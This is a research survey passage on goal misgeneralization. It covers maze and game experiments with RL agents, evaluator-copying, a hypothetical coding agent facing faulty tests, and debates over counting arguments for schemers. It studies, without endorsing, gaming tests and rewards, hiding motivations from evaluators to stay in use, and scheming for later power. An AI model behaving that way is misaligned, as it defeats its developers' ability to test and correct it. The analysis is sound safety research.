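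The second task tested two visual features, colour and shape, instead of location. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agent generalized by colour rather than shape.

In their third task, the two possible goals did not predict reward equally well. Agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, but the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

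An agent's behaviour can also fall between the proxy and the intended goal. In their study of goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. Shields protected the agents but earned no reward. Agents trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters were gone. They collected fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step games, but still collected some. Training on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, fixed the problem.

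### What looked like a preference for colour

The yellow gem result has a more mundane explanation than a general preference for colour.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents on simplified versions of the task and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

The original test had a flaw. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the red line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. In many trials, then, the agent may have gone to the gem because the line was missing from its input.

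Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, so both objects were always visible and reachable. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determined each agent's starting weights and training levels. Each agent then played 1,000 test levels. Agents heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

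Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this, because neither line is yellow.

The explanation lies in how the network receives colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so on a black background the objects look like this:

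| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | line | line |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem |
| Red line | line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line |

An agent can find the yellow line using the red or green channel alone. Suppose it uses only green. Given a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem, because only the gem appears in that channel, and so it seems to prefer colour. Given a green line and a yellow gem, both appear, and the line looks exactly like the training goal in that channel. If the agent goes to the line, it seems to prefer shape. An agent that uses only red would show the opposite pattern.

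The reward does not favour either channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the original background textures led the agents to prefer one, because the textures' colours are unevenly spread across the channels. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference.

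If the channel explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They did, but the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, so something else must also matter. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape. The researchers also trained 100 agents on a red line, which appears in only one channel, and expected them all to choose a yellow line over a red gem. About half chose the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

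"Prefers colour" is therefore a poor description of what these agents learned. It summarises a choice between two particular objects, and the same agent could appear to prefer shape if one of them were a different colour. A useful description would name the property the network detects and let us correctly predict which object the agent will choose from new pairs. People naturally sort objects by colour and shape, but a network may divide up its input differently.

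### Variation across random seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. When both lines were pure red, green or blue, another did worse than an agent moving at random. Searching so many results is bound to turn up some flukes, and the researchers dismiss one odd set of preferences as probably a statistical artefact. But each agent played 1,000 levels per pair, so chance is unlikely to explain the strongest preferences.

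How much the feature a network relies on varies across seeds seems to depend more on how unequal the features are than on whether the network is a classifier or an agent. All three image classifier architectures that Scimeca and colleagues trained, with ten seeds each, strongly preferred colour, but networks trained on equally simple slab features came to rely on different ones depending on their starting weights. On textured backgrounds, most agents made the same choice between the red line and the yellow gem. On black backgrounds, where the red and green channels were about equally useful, the agents split between the two.

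The comparison is loose because no experiment has measured this spread in both kinds of network with the same features. Reinforcement learning also has another source of variation, because an agent's early choices affect what it experiences next. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite work by D'Amour and colleagues, who found similar effects in other kinds of machine learning. Models retrained with a new seed did equally well on ordinary tests but differed on unfamiliar data.

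Classifier studies with ten seeds can show which feature networks usually rely on, but they provide little information about rare exceptions. Ten runs would miss a behaviour found in one agent in ten about 35% of the time, and would have only a 2% chance of including a behaviour found in one agent in 512.

### Training on one goal and then another

Agents may also differ because they trained on something else first. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how earlier goals affect what an agent pursues later. Their agents moved around 8-by-8 mazes, earning 1 point for reaching a goal object and losing 0.1 for every other step. The goal was one of 12 objects, each a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring in black, red or blue.

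Each training stage lasted 3 million steps and had a fixed goal, such as a red cross. Since the goal's colour and shape never varied within a stage, either one identified it perfectly. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals. This produced 108 agents. Another 190 agents, trained with a second object in the maze that earned no reward, brought the total to 298.

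Brown and Young then gave every agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between, including some with a new colour (green) or new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond). Each agent played 100 episodes per pair, which came to more than 8 million episodes across all agents.

The researchers first checked whether each agent's choices were consistent enough to describe as preferences. They gave every object a score, as in the Elo rating system for chess players, so that a larger difference between two objects' scores means a more predictable choice between them. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs predicted which object it preferred in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, although nothing in training had required such consistency.

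Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour did, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues reported. But which mattered more depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

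Earlier goals continued to affect behaviour after training on new ones:

- **Persistence.** An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. On average, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in agents that had never trained on them.
- **Strengthening and inhibition.** When an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger. Its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross.
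- **Order.** If two goals shared a feature, swapping their order could significantly change the final preferences. If they shared nothing, order had little effect.

In the second stage of the red diamond and red cross example, "red" and "cross" identify the goal equally well. The cross normally has more influence, but the agent already reaches the goal by following red, so there is less pressure to learn the cross. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation.

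### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young built a simple model to predict an agent's preferences from its sequence of goals. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and an agent is more likely to choose an object of higher value. Training on a goal raises its value to a fixed target, fitted at about 1.43. The goal's features share the increase in proportion to their *salience*, a measure of how quickly each gains value. The fitted saliences include 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds.

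A simplified calculation, which starts every value at zero and ignores interactions between features, shows how this produces all three effects. Training on a red diamond gives red a value of 0.81 and diamonds 0.63. A red cross therefore starts the second stage with a value of 0.81, so that stage adds only 0.63, of which 0.41 goes to crosses.

| Training sequence | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
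| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

In the middle row, the value of diamonds persists through the second stage, while the value of crosses is less than half what it would be without the earlier training. In the last row, where the cross came first, the cross keeps its full value.

The full model has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all 298 agents. It correctly predicted which object an agent would favour in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% when Brown and Young counted only episodes in which the agent reached one of the two objects. These figures are for the data used to fit the model, but its prediction error was almost as low on training sequences left out of the fitting. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of two-stage agents much better than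 chance.

A version of the model that used only the latest goal was right 77.3% of the time, so an agent's earlier training matters. A version given both goals but not their order was right 87.1% of the time, almost as often as the full model. Order can matter a great deal for particular pairs of goals, but it explains little of the overall variation.

All the agents used the same architecture and training algorithm. Brown and Young trained only one agent per sequence, so the averages are more reliable than the individual examples. A second agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross might behave differently from the first.

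### Seeking out levels where the goals conflict

If agents learn the wrong goal because the two goals rarely conflict in training, one remedy is to make conflicts more common. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in 13-by-13 mazes. In one task, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the episode ended when the mouse reached either. A third task used keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of "distinguishing levels" from 0.001% to 10%, and also tested 0% and 100%. In these levels, pursuing the proxy goal could reduce the agent's reward.

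Agents trained in the ordinary way on a fixed mixture of levels went to the corner instead of the cheese unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of the mixture. The threshold was also about 10% in the keys and chests task, but about 1% in the dish task.

They tested an alternative that chooses training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent earns. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. A program that looks for high-regret levels will therefore show the mouse more of the levels it gets wrong.

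The ideal version of this method is *minimax regret*, which minimizes the agent's regret on the worst possible mixture of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of this optimum is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of levels from the same set. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level and that the search for high-regret levels is perfect.

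Practical methods only approximate this. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another also makes edited copies of them, for example by moving a wall. In the corner task, every version tested learned to reach the cheese when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing, and some needed fewer. The most successful version used edited copies and calculated the best possible reward exactly from the map. It was highly robust in all three tasks even when distinguishing levels made up 0.001% of the total.

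Exact regret is rarely available in practice, so the more practical versions estimated it by using the highest reward an agent had ever earned in a level in place of the best possible reward. In the keys and chests task, agents rarely earned a high reward in distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimate was unreliable and the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

Longer ordinary training was not a good substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish task, it eventually helped when 0.1% of levels distinguished between the two goals. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

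The dish task also shows that making a proxy easier to detect can make agents more likely to pursue it. The network received the cheese's position in one input channel and the dish's position in six identical ones. When the researchers used only one channel for the dish, all the methods became fairly robust, even with few distinguishing levels. Adding channels made ordinary training much more likely to produce agents that went to the dish, although the dish predicted the reward no better than before. The extra channels affected regret-based training much less.

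When the two goals agree on every training level, replaying existing levels can't help, because none of them distinguishes the goals. The editing method succeeded in this case only when the researchers allowed it to move the cheese independently of the corner or dish, or to change the numbers of keys and chests. It could then create levels where the goals conflicted, and rewards on those levels could train the agent to pursue the correct one.

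## Whether the results predict a proxy goal or the intended one

The experiments on features and small agents suggest an argument about trained agents in general:

1. Training reward often fits several goals equally well.
2. In such a tie, a network adopts the goal that is easiest to extract.
3. A proxy goal is usually easier to extract than the intended goal.
4. Trained agents therefore tend to adopt proxy goals.

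The claim about extraction comes from work on classifiers and language models. Much of the rest goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). In it, Hubinger and colleagues considered *mesa-optimizers*, learned programs that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective, and asked why that objective might differ from the training objective. One example is a cleaning robot that has learned to maximize the dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well while the floor is the easiest source of dust, but given the chance it might vacuum the soil out of a potted plant.

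Hubinger and colleagues argued from theory, because they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Langosco and colleagues continued the argument alongside their experiments on games. They expect complex environments to be full of proxies, many of which are simpler than the intended goal or bring reward sooner.

### Exact ties and near ties

In symbols, the condition that makes an environment ambiguous between a training objective U and another goal Ũ, according to Friedl and colleagues, is

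Π*(U, σ) = Π*(Ũ, σ) for every σ in S.

Here S is the set of training distributions, and Π*(U, σ) is the set of policies that are best for U under the distribution σ.

Under this strict definition, the game of keys and chests is not ambiguous between collecting keys and opening chests, because an agent could collect every key and open no chests. Even so, the trained agents collected keys they didn't need.

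Real training may include some situations where the proxy and intended goals call for different actions. One such situation can be enough to break an exact tie between the goals, but in the maze experiments ordinary training did not remove the proxy goal when these situations were rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore define a proxy goal as one that calls for similar behaviour in most training situations, not all. Their regret-based remedy works only if the designers can generate situations where the goals differ and reward the right behaviour in them.

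Adding situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal makes matters worse when the proxy is predicting a person's labels. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. It could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These policies differ only on code that the engineer misjudges, and the labels for that code reward predicting what the engineer would say.

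Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent gives the evaluator's answers, mistakes included. They also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, a training method that doesn't favor any optimal agent over another may still produce one that copies the evaluator. More varied data can therefore separate the goal of reaching a coin from that of reaching a wall, but it can't separate telling the truth from repeating the evaluator's opinion unless the evaluation also improves.

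### A goal has to guide action

In the experiments on colour and shape, the network only had to name a class, and every training image was labelled. An agent has to turn what it detects into a series of actions, often with no reward until the end, and its actions also generate its training data. The feature that is easiest to detect may therefore not give the goal that is easiest to pursue. For example, the coin in CoinRun is easy to see, but an agent can move right without locating it.

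The timing of reward can also carry information that training fails to use. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, with reward only for the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that aims to press the button behaves the same way as one that aims to light the lamp, so a method that selects agents by their behaviour can't distinguish them. Actor-critic training does use timing, because the critic learns to predict future reward. In CoinRun, however, the actor and the critic learned different proxies, so even if a critic learned to value the lamp, the actor might not pursue it.

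The solution a model learns can also depend on the strategies it tries first. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this as a rich-get-richer effect. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) suggest in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that many language models finish reinforcement learning without exploiting flaws in the reward because they never happened to try.

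For a language model that reasons before it acts, the same action can also follow from different reasoning. Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, argue that reward determines a model's motivations even less than it determines the model's actions. They cite evidence that training on correct outcomes can still increase reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) if the model's written reasoning considers exploits, and that changing the prompts during training can alter how a model generalizes without affecting its behaviour in training. They acknowledge that none of these results cleanly isolates the effect of motivation.

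It may also be a mistake to look for a separate goal inside the network. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, describe a hospital system in which a language model proposes operation plans and a classifier picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system's behaviour depends on which plans the language model tends to propose, as well as on the classifier's score, which looks like the system's goal. If the language model proposed vastly more plans, Belrose and Pope expect that the chosen plan would be one that fools the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room without performing the surgery, rather than a clever scheme to prevent lawsuits.

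These differences weaken the claim that ease of extraction determines which of several goals a network learns when all of them fit the training equally well, but there is some direct evidence for it. Cruz and colleagues found that extractability helped predict what GPT-2 learned from reinforcement learning, though the features in their tasks were parts of the prompt rather than outcomes the model had to bring about. The objects in Brown and Young's mazes are closer to goals, but the researchers estimated each feature's influence from the behaviour of trained agents, so their results don't show that a measurement made before training would have predicted that influence.

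### Whether the proxy is the easier goal

One reason Hubinger and colleagues give for expecting proxies to be easier to learn is that they require less computation. People care directly about food, pain and company, which generally helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child who stubbed a toe would have to work out that the injury slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A program with useful proxies as its goals can skip such inferences and use the computation for planning. A penalty on computing time would therefore favour proxies, even if the intended goal were no more complex to describe.

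Another reason is the order in which abilities develop. To pursue a proxy, an agent needs to predict how its actions affect that proxy. To pursue the intended goal through the proxy, it also needs to know how the proxy affects the goal, which is useless knowledge until the agent can influence the proxy. Gradient descent makes changes that help immediately, so Hubinger and colleagues suggest that agents might become good at pursuing proxies first and perhaps adopt the intended goal later. In an exact tie, that later step would not increase reward.

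They also argue that there are many possible proxies, so some will probably be simpler to describe than the intended goal. If an intended goal and nine proxies each had the same chance of being the simplest, the intended goal would be the simplest only one time in ten. Pretraining could make those chances unequal. Hubinger and colleagues say that a goal needs an especially complex description when the learner's inputs contain little information about it, as early humans' senses gave them no information about DNA. A language model's training text, by contrast, contains a great deal about what people want.

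Mallen and Shlegeris likewise think that developers' intended motivations may start with an advantage, since developers describe them to the model and human writing contains examples of them. Riché and colleagues consider models reasonably well-intentioned after instruction training, at least in familiar situations. They worry more about the heavy reinforcement learning that follows, which could change a model's character unpredictably.

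However, pretraining may also make "whatever the grader approves" easy to learn, because people write about exams, tests and ways of gaming them. This goal also has an advantage because it applies to many tasks. *Physics of RL* (2026) studies this effect with a simple mathematical model. In each attempt at a task, the network uses either reasoning about how to earn reward or a skill specific to the task, and both methods can eventually earn full reward. The network comes to rely on reasoning about reward if that method starts out more successful or improves fast enough to catch up.

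In simulations, adding more kinds of task made reward-seeking more likely to dominate. This result assumes that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. The model also assumes that practice at one method never improves the other, an assumption its author thinks is probably unrealistic. The model is still useful for choosing what to measure, which includes how successful each method is at the start, how fast it improves, and how well it transfers.

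The intended goal may therefore be easier than many of the proxies in the game experiments but harder than the grader's approval. Counting the proxies doesn't show which goal is easiest for a particular model.

### A coding agent whose tests are always right

Suppose a pretrained language model learns to write software by reinforcement learning. It receives a written specification and earns reward when its program passes a set of tests. The tests are so thorough that, throughout training, a program passes exactly when it is correct. The intended goal is correct code, while passing the tests and earning reward are both proxies. All three goals lead to the same programs in training, so Friedl and colleagues would call the environment ambiguous between them.

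The theories make different predictions about which goal the agent will adopt, and each requires different measurements before training:

| What decides the tie | Prediction | What to measure in the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of extraction | The goal that the model can learn from the fewest examples | Description length of each goal, using programs for which the goals differ |
| Exploration | The goal behind the approach the model tries most often, or improves at soonest | How often it works from the specification, the tests or the likely grading, and how often each approach succeeds |
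| Savings in computation | Probably passing the tests, especially if training penalizes long reasoning | How much reasoning the model needs to pursue each goal |
| Transfer between tasks | Earning reward, if training covers many kinds of task | Whether reasoning about reward on one task helps on others |
| Earlier training | Whichever goal earlier stages rewarded | Which goal the model already follows when the goals conflict |

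A probe that recognizes correct code may not be enough to measure ease of extraction, because the agent has to write code, not just judge it. It would be better to train a separate copy of the starting model to pursue each goal, on tasks where the goals conflict, and compare how many examples each copy needs. The theory based on the number of solutions gives no usable prediction here, because random weights would practically never produce a working coding agent.

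A single training run would do little to distinguish the theories if they all predicted the same goal. A more informative test would use models for which the theories predict different goals, or make one goal easier to learn with extra training beforehand and check whether the outcome changes. Lovering and colleagues suggested a similar intervention for features.

After training, the conflict examples have to be ones where the goals require different programs. Tests with gaps are a poor choice, because an agent that cares only about passing may still write correct code out of habit. A test that contradicts the specification is better, since no program can satisfy both. To distinguish the goal of passing the tests from the goal of earning reward, developers can credibly offer the model high reward for harmful or unproductive behaviour, which Mallen and Shlegeris call an "honest test".

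| Conflict example | Pursues correct code | Pursues passing tests | Pursues reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test contradicts the specification | Follows the specification | Satisfies the faulty test | Satisfies the faulty test |
| The tests are sound, but broken code would earn more reward | Writes correct code | Writes correct code | Writes broken code |

An agent might also satisfy the faulty test because it believes the developers want it to. Mallen and Shlegeris note that training could change what a model believes its developers want instead of changing its motivations. The instructions should therefore state that the specification takes priority over the tests. Researchers would also need to check that the agent can tell the test is faulty. They would need to give the same examples to the model from before training to see what training changed. As with the maze agents, several training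 runs would show whether the result depends on the random seed.

The agent may not fit neatly into any column. *What goals will AIs have?* includes distorted versions of the written goals among its hypotheses, and Mallen and Shlegeris expect that some models will have a *kludge*, a mixture of motivations that apply in different contexts. For example, an agent might follow the specification for banking software but satisfy faulty tests in programming exercises. Detecting such a mixture would require conflict examples from many contexts.

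Conflict examples are least reliable for an agent that recognizes them as tests. An agent that wants to remain in use might turn down the extra reward for broken code to hide its motivation, making it look like one that pursues correct code. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls this kind of problem, where developers can't safely and directly test whether they have succeeded, the central difficulty with advanced systems. Developers risk little by giving a coding agent a faulty test, but it would be too dangerous to offer an agent a real opportunity to take control just to see what it does.

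### The dispute over counting possible goals

Some arguments that advanced AI will have unintended goals rely on how many such goals there are. Hubinger and colleagues argue that when training can't distinguish between many objectives, most of the mesa-optimizers that do well will have the wrong one. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* makes a related argument about *schemers*, models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. A great many long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme, whereas a model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. According to this argument, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer, other things equal.

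Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and almost every function that gets those 992 right gets nearly all the others wrong. The network still generalized to new problems, even though networks can represent functions that generalize badly. Researchers who deliberately trained for poor generalization found networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly and did no better than chance on new data.

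They blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities should have equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. This rule can give different answers depending on how the possibilities are described. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle.

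The feature experiments support part of this criticism. In the grid of three colours and three shapes, 729 rules fit the training data. Picking one uniformly at random would give the pure colour rule one time in 729, but trained networks strongly preferred colour.

But the same experiments show a gap in the reply. Belrose and Pope conclude that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalize as people want, and their main evidence is that networks perform well on new data. As with the stars and moons, good performance on new data shows that a network hasn't memorized the training set, but not that it has learned the feature the designers intended.

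Belrose and Pope also argue that exact goals may not exist. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. Where small black dots are usually flies, natural selection can't distinguish a frog that aims at flies from one that aims at black dots. In their view, there is no fact about which it really aims at, and selection only has to produce animals that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That may be right about frogs, but there is still a practical question of whether a coding agent that later meets a faulty test will satisfy the test or follow the specification, regardless of whether we say it has a goal.

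They also doubt arguments from simplicity. Calling a goal simple explains nothing if "simple" just means "likely", and under any other meaning, someone has to show that training favours simple goals. They add that networks tend to learn functions that change little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. This objection is stronger against schemers than against ordinary proxies, because a coding agent can try to pass every test it sees without planning anything or changing its behaviour.

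*Counting arguments in AI safety* takes the middle position that counting provides some evidence, but less the further it is from how systems are actually trained. A commenter argues that goals compatible with human survival make up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of possibilities. The author replies by analogy that very few possible DNA sequences would produce an animal with legs, but evolution has produced many such animals.

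The four-step argument at the start of this section relies on a measured preference for features that are easier to extract, so it doesn't depend on counting. But without counting, there is one less reason to think that the easiest goal will be a proxy.

### How training selects motivations

The behavioral selection model of Mallen and Shlegeris replaces counting with cause and effect. It treats a model's behaviour as the product of many *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it favours cause training to strengthen it. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from another model. They identify three kinds of motivation that could earn the maximum:

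- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or something else closely tied to gaining influence over the deployed model.
- Schemers want something that such influence would help them to achieve later.
- Kludges combine narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the scoring model.

If the reward is flawed, the intended motivation earns less than these, so training works against it. With perfect tests and no other source of reward, it would earn just as much. The outcome would then depend on what Mallen and Shlegeris call the prior, meaning every influence on a model's motivations other than selection by behaviour. Some of these influences conflict. For example, the number of possible long-term goals favours schemers, while a preference for fast computation favours kludges.

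Mallen and Shlegeris offer Bayesian updating as a rough analogy for this. The analogy can mislead when two goals do equally well in training, because reinforcement learning can increase one goal's small initial advantage, whereas Bayes' rule would leave the odds unchanged.

After training, developers also test models, reject some and adjust the training. Ideally this favours the intended motivation, because a model that openly pursues reward would fail a well-designed test. It could also favour schemers that are good at passing the tests.

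Researchers disagree about how far the small experiments apply to advanced models. Langosco and colleagues warn that it may be very hard to predict the goals of highly advanced systems if their tasks are full of proxies. Cruz and colleagues think similar biases may appear when models learn from human or AI feedback, but caution that realistic tasks involve many features at once. Brown and Young see their mazes as a foundation for studying frontier models, but expect their finding that shape mattered more than colour to hold only for convolutional networks. Belrose and Pope prefer to predict an AI's goals from the behaviour shown in its training data, but acknowledge that this does not settle which patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

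Supporters of the behavioral selection model see limits to it. Mallen and Shlegeris say that it will be of little help if each training step depends heavily on earlier ones, as when an early penalty stops a model from ever trying a strategy again. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that the original left out a model's own reflection, which might be the main source of its motivations. The post also predicts that motivations will keep changing during deployment as models gain better memory and communicate more with one another. If so, even a correct prediction of an agent's goal at the end of training might not hold for long.
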